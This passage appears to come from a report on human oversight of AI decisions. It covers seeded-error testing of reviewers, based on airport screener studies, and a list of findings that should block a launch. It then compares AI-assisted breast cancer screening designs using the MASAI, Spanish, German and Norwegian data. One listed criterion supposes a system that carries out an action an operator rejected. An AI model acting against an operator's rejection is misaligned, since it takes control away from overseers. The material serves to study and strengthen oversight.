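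Buser and colleagues calculated how many seeded threats an airport needs to tell individual screeners apart. They measured reliability, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year of data, 93 seeded threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 1.71 times as many threats, or 159. By the last half-year, reaching 0.8 required 324 threats, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. Detection rates had risen so much that most screeners scored near the top, perhaps because they had improved or had learned to recognise the images. Airports can reduce this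 problem by regularly replacing the threats that everybody catches.

### Do added errors destroy trust?

Bainbridge considered this method and warned against one version of it, in which designers artificially make the computer fail more often. She argued that the operator would then stop trusting the computer. Airports mostly avoid this problem because they add fake threats to the bags rather than faults to the X-ray machine, so finding a fake threat gives a screener no reason to distrust the machine.

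Her warning applies more directly to people who review an AI, because a seeded error looks like the AI's own mistake. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the team seeds errors in another 2%, reviewers will see five times as many errors as the AI really makes, and may then reject good advice. The team can reduce this risk by telling reviewers in advance that some errors are seeded, revealing each one as soon as they have decided, and publishing the AI's real error rate separately. The airport studies did not measure trust in an AI, so a team should watch whether reviewers reject more correct cases after seeding starts. A small rise may be acceptable if reviewers previously trusted the AI too much.

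Seeded errors also have to be harmless. The software should remove each one after the reviewer's decision, even if the reviewer approved it, so that no customer receives a fake refusal and no agent runs a dangerous command. The errors should include omissions and serious but rare faults, because a team that seeds only obvious mistakes will get a score that is too high. Dong and colleagues found that raters caught 55% of planted errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two.

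Seeding doesn't replace covert tests of the whole system. A screener who presses the button and learns that the threat wasn't artificial may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Covert tests can catch this mistake, and they also cover hand searches and the other steps after an alarm.

### Live trials and later checks

A live trial includes interruptions, real consequences and weeks of boredom, none of which a simulation reproduces well. The organisation should keep the old arrangement running for most cases, decide beforehand which results would end the trial, and continue long enough for the novelty to wear off. If it can randomly assign cases to the two arrangements, as a large Swedish mammography trial did, it can also tell whether the new one caused any change in results.

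Small trials are bad at revealing overload. Waymo's confirmation requests, for example, caused a backlog only after its fleet had grown. A trial with 5% of the cases should therefore have about 5% of the planned staff, and colleagues should be ready to step in. The team can then simulate a surge at full scale.

After the launch, the organisation should keep seeding errors and auditing a sample of unreviewed cases. Live estimates of operators' load can help explain a bad result, but they don't replace these checks. Chatrath and colleagues would repeat the whole test whenever the AI, its tools or the mix of cases changes materially. The organisation should also repeat it after introducing a new rota or taking on many new reviewers, since the original result depended on the people as well.

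### Findings that should stop a launch

- In a foreseeable busy hour, cases arrive faster than operators can review them properly, and nothing slows the arrivals or makes the AI wait safely.
- Slower operators need more time to take over than a failure takes to do harm.
- The lower end of the interval for the detection rate is below the figure that the safety calculation assumes.
- Operators miss most seeded errors of one serious kind, even if they catch most errors overall.
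- The AI fails during the simulation, operators go on approving its output, and no other check raises the alarm.
- Detection falls below the required rate before the end of a normal shift.
- An operator rejects an action and the system carries it out anyway.

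## Breast cancer screening as a comparison of designs

Breast cancer screening is one of the few services where researchers have tried several ways of dividing work between experts and AI on large numbers of real cases. Radiologists look for the same thing in every design, but each design uses their time differently.

In many European programmes, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In Norway in 2024, for every 1,000 women screened, radiologists made 2,000 readings, discussed 72 examinations at a joint meeting, called back 32 women for further tests and found about six cancers (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

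The second reading adds little to that total. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one more cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### The Swedish trial

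The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden tested whether AI could direct the second reading to the women most likely to need it. Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with the help of an AI system called Transpara, which scored each examination from 1 to 10 for its risk of cancer:

- For scores 1 to 9, one radiologist read the examination.
- For a score of 10, two radiologists read it.
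- For scores 8 to 10, the radiologists first read the images unmarked, then saw marks on the areas the AI found suspicious.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. They made the final decision about every woman, though they were instructed to call back the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Every woman therefore got some expert attention, and the AI influenced how much.

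Lång and colleagues found 44% fewer readings with AI in an interim analysis of 80,033 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same reduction for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

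| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Later cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Later cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41; 95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial's main purpose was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

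The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply about 82 later cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the two percentages are 338 ÷ (338 + 82) and 262 ÷ (262 + 93). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have harmed the woman, so treating them would not benefit her.

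The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group. These cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which is somewhat reassuring. The trial supports the claim that radiologists can safely make 44% fewer readings more strongly than the claim that finding the extra cancers will save lives.

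### Where the readings went

The interim results show that some of the remaining work was much more productive than the rest. The last column is based on 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues used to estimate the time saved.

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 4 hours |
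| 10 (two readers) | 2,875 | 208 | About 33 minutes |

Triage also made the single readings more monotonous. Radiologists found a cancer in about one in 1,000 examinations with scores from 1 to 9, compared with about one in 200 under ordinary double reading. People miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, and a low score gives a radiologist another reason to expect no cancer.

Lång and colleagues chose to show the scores partly because of this bias. They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to make radiologists less likely to miss a cancer. That may be a good use of the bias overall, but it makes the single reader a weak check on a cancer that the AI has scored as low risk.

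### Clearing examinations without a human reader

In a more radical design, nobody reads the low-risk examinations. The interim figures imply that if MASAI had cleared scores 1 to 7 this way, it would have reduced readings by about 81% compared with double reading, instead of 44%. It would also have missed six of the 244 cancers it found.

Spanish researchers tested this kind of design in the AITIC trial, published in March 2026. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women called back also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

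*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each chose whether to use the AI. It tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist dismissed an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists accepted about half of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

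After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that detection was 17.6% higher with AI. They then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

The German calculation predicts fewer recalls, while the Spanish trial had more. The software, thresholds and patients differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Another possible reason is that the calculation assumes radiologists would treat the remaining examinations just as they did before, an assumption that a live trial doesn't require.

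The trade-off between reducing human reading and missing cancers has probably improved as AI has got better. In 2019, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* estimated that excluding 47% of examinations from human reading would also exclude 7% of those with cancer. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which found that AI could remove about 70% of human reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The two studies used different patients and images, so better software may not explain the whole difference.

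| Design | Human reading saved | Cancers found at screening | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader for most, two for high risk (Sweden) | 44% | 5.0 → 6.4 per 1,000 | Randomised trial |
| No reader for low risk (Spain) | About 64% | 6.3 → 7.3 per 1,000 | Live trial |
| No reader for low risk (Germany) | 57% | 5.7 → 6.7 per 1,000 | Calculation from live screening |
| No reader for low risk (Norway) | About 70% | 2.7% missed | Past examinations |

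The share of cancers that an AI misses depends on which cancers researchers count. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives the AI's scores for 1,254 cancers. The AI gave scores from 1 to 7 to 26 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (3%), but to 109 of the 305 that appeared between screenings (36%). Clearing low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist would not have caused those 109 misses, since radiologists had already missed them, and many may have been invisible at the time. But it would remove any chance of a person finding such cancers.

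Random checks of cleared examinations would reveal few missed cancers, since radiologists can find a cancer in only about one in 5,000 of these examinations. Cancer registries give screening programmes better feedback, because they record many of the missed cancers when doctors eventually diagnose them. Few other services that use AI to clear cases have such a reliable way to learn about its mistakes.

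The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight may also limit this design. Hovda and colleagues note, however, that how to interpret the requirement is still unsettled, and that it might eventually allow AI to read low-risk mammograms alone.

### What happens to the remaining work

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer, and an AI clears 70% of examinations while missing 2% of the cancers. These figures are illustrative but fairly close to the Norwegian ones.

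| | Examinations | Cancers | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before clearing | 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| Cleared by the AI | 700 | 0.1 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Left for radiologists | 300 | 4.9 | 1 in 61 |

Cancers become about three times as common in the examinations that people read. This should help detection, because radiologists who expect more cancers need less evidence to call a woman back. They can also raise more false alarms per examination without increasing the total. If they used to call back 15 healthy women in every 1,000, they could now call back 15 of the remaining 295 healthy women, or about 5%.

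But radiologists' threshold for flagging a mammogram could fall too far. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested an extreme case using mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. At the women's original screenings, radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, three radiologists read the mammograms without knowing how many of the women had cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

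In signal detection terms, their threshold fell from about 0.9 to −0.2, which fits the explanation that they came to expect cancer. Their sensitivity also fell, from about 2.3 to 1.3, so they were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. That may be because they didn't have the earlier images and patient histories that the original radiologists had. A list in which one examination in 61 shows cancer would presumably change radiologists' behaviour much less than one in which half do.

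The remaining examinations also take longer. In the German study, radiologists who used the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations it had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. With 56.7% tagged as normal, the overall average is:

0.567 × 39 + 0.433 × 67 = 51 seconds

Clearing the normal examinations would therefore remove 57% of readings but only 43% of reading time. A department that cut its reading hours by 57% would have about three-quarters of the time it needed. The normal examinations may be closer in difficulty to the rest than these times suggest, because radiologists could see the "normal" tag and may have hurried.

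Extra recalls use up more of the time saved. Hovda and colleagues assume that each reading takes one minute and each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time. At those rates, clearing 64% of examinations in a double-reading programme saves about 21 hours per 1,000 women. An increase in recalls like Spain's, from 48 to 55 per 1,000, would use up seven of those hours. They also calculate that if AI replaced one of Norway's two readers but recalls rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, radiologists would have more work than before.

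A protected-workload design would therefore schedule enough time for radiologists to handle both the slower readings and the extra recalls, instead of keeping the old target of 50 or 60 readings an hour.

### Fatigue, skill and single reading

MASAI counted readings but did not measure how long they took or how tired radiologists were. Fewer readings could leave them less tired, but hospitals could also fill the saved time with other work. The saving would also be modest. Reading screening mammograms takes up 9% of Norwegian breast radiologists' work, so replacing one of the two readers would free about 4.5%. When Britain's EDITH trial of AI screening was about to start recruiting, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warned that the technology would not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

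The trial also doesn't show whether radiologists would lose skill after years of working with AI. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so about half of their sessions were unaided. Radiologists at a hospital that used AI for every examination wouldn't get this unaided practice. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI.

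The results may not carry over to the United States. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) points out that women there are screened every year and that one radiologist normally reads each examination, so there is no second reading to remove. If an American clinic adopted MASAI's rule and about 7% of its examinations scored 10, as in Sweden, it would have to add a second reading for that 7%. The AI might still improve detection, but the clinic could reduce the number of readings only by letting the AI clear some examinations alone.

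The same design could perform differently in another country, even one that also uses double reading. MASAI used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and one reading centre. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites, its scores had shifted enough to need a new threshold. Such a shift can affect workload as well as accuracy. If an AI expected to clear 70% of examinations clears only 60%, radiologists have 400 to read per 1,000 women instead of 300, a third more than the rota allows for. A department should therefore measure how many examinations the AI clears locally before reducing radiologists' hours.
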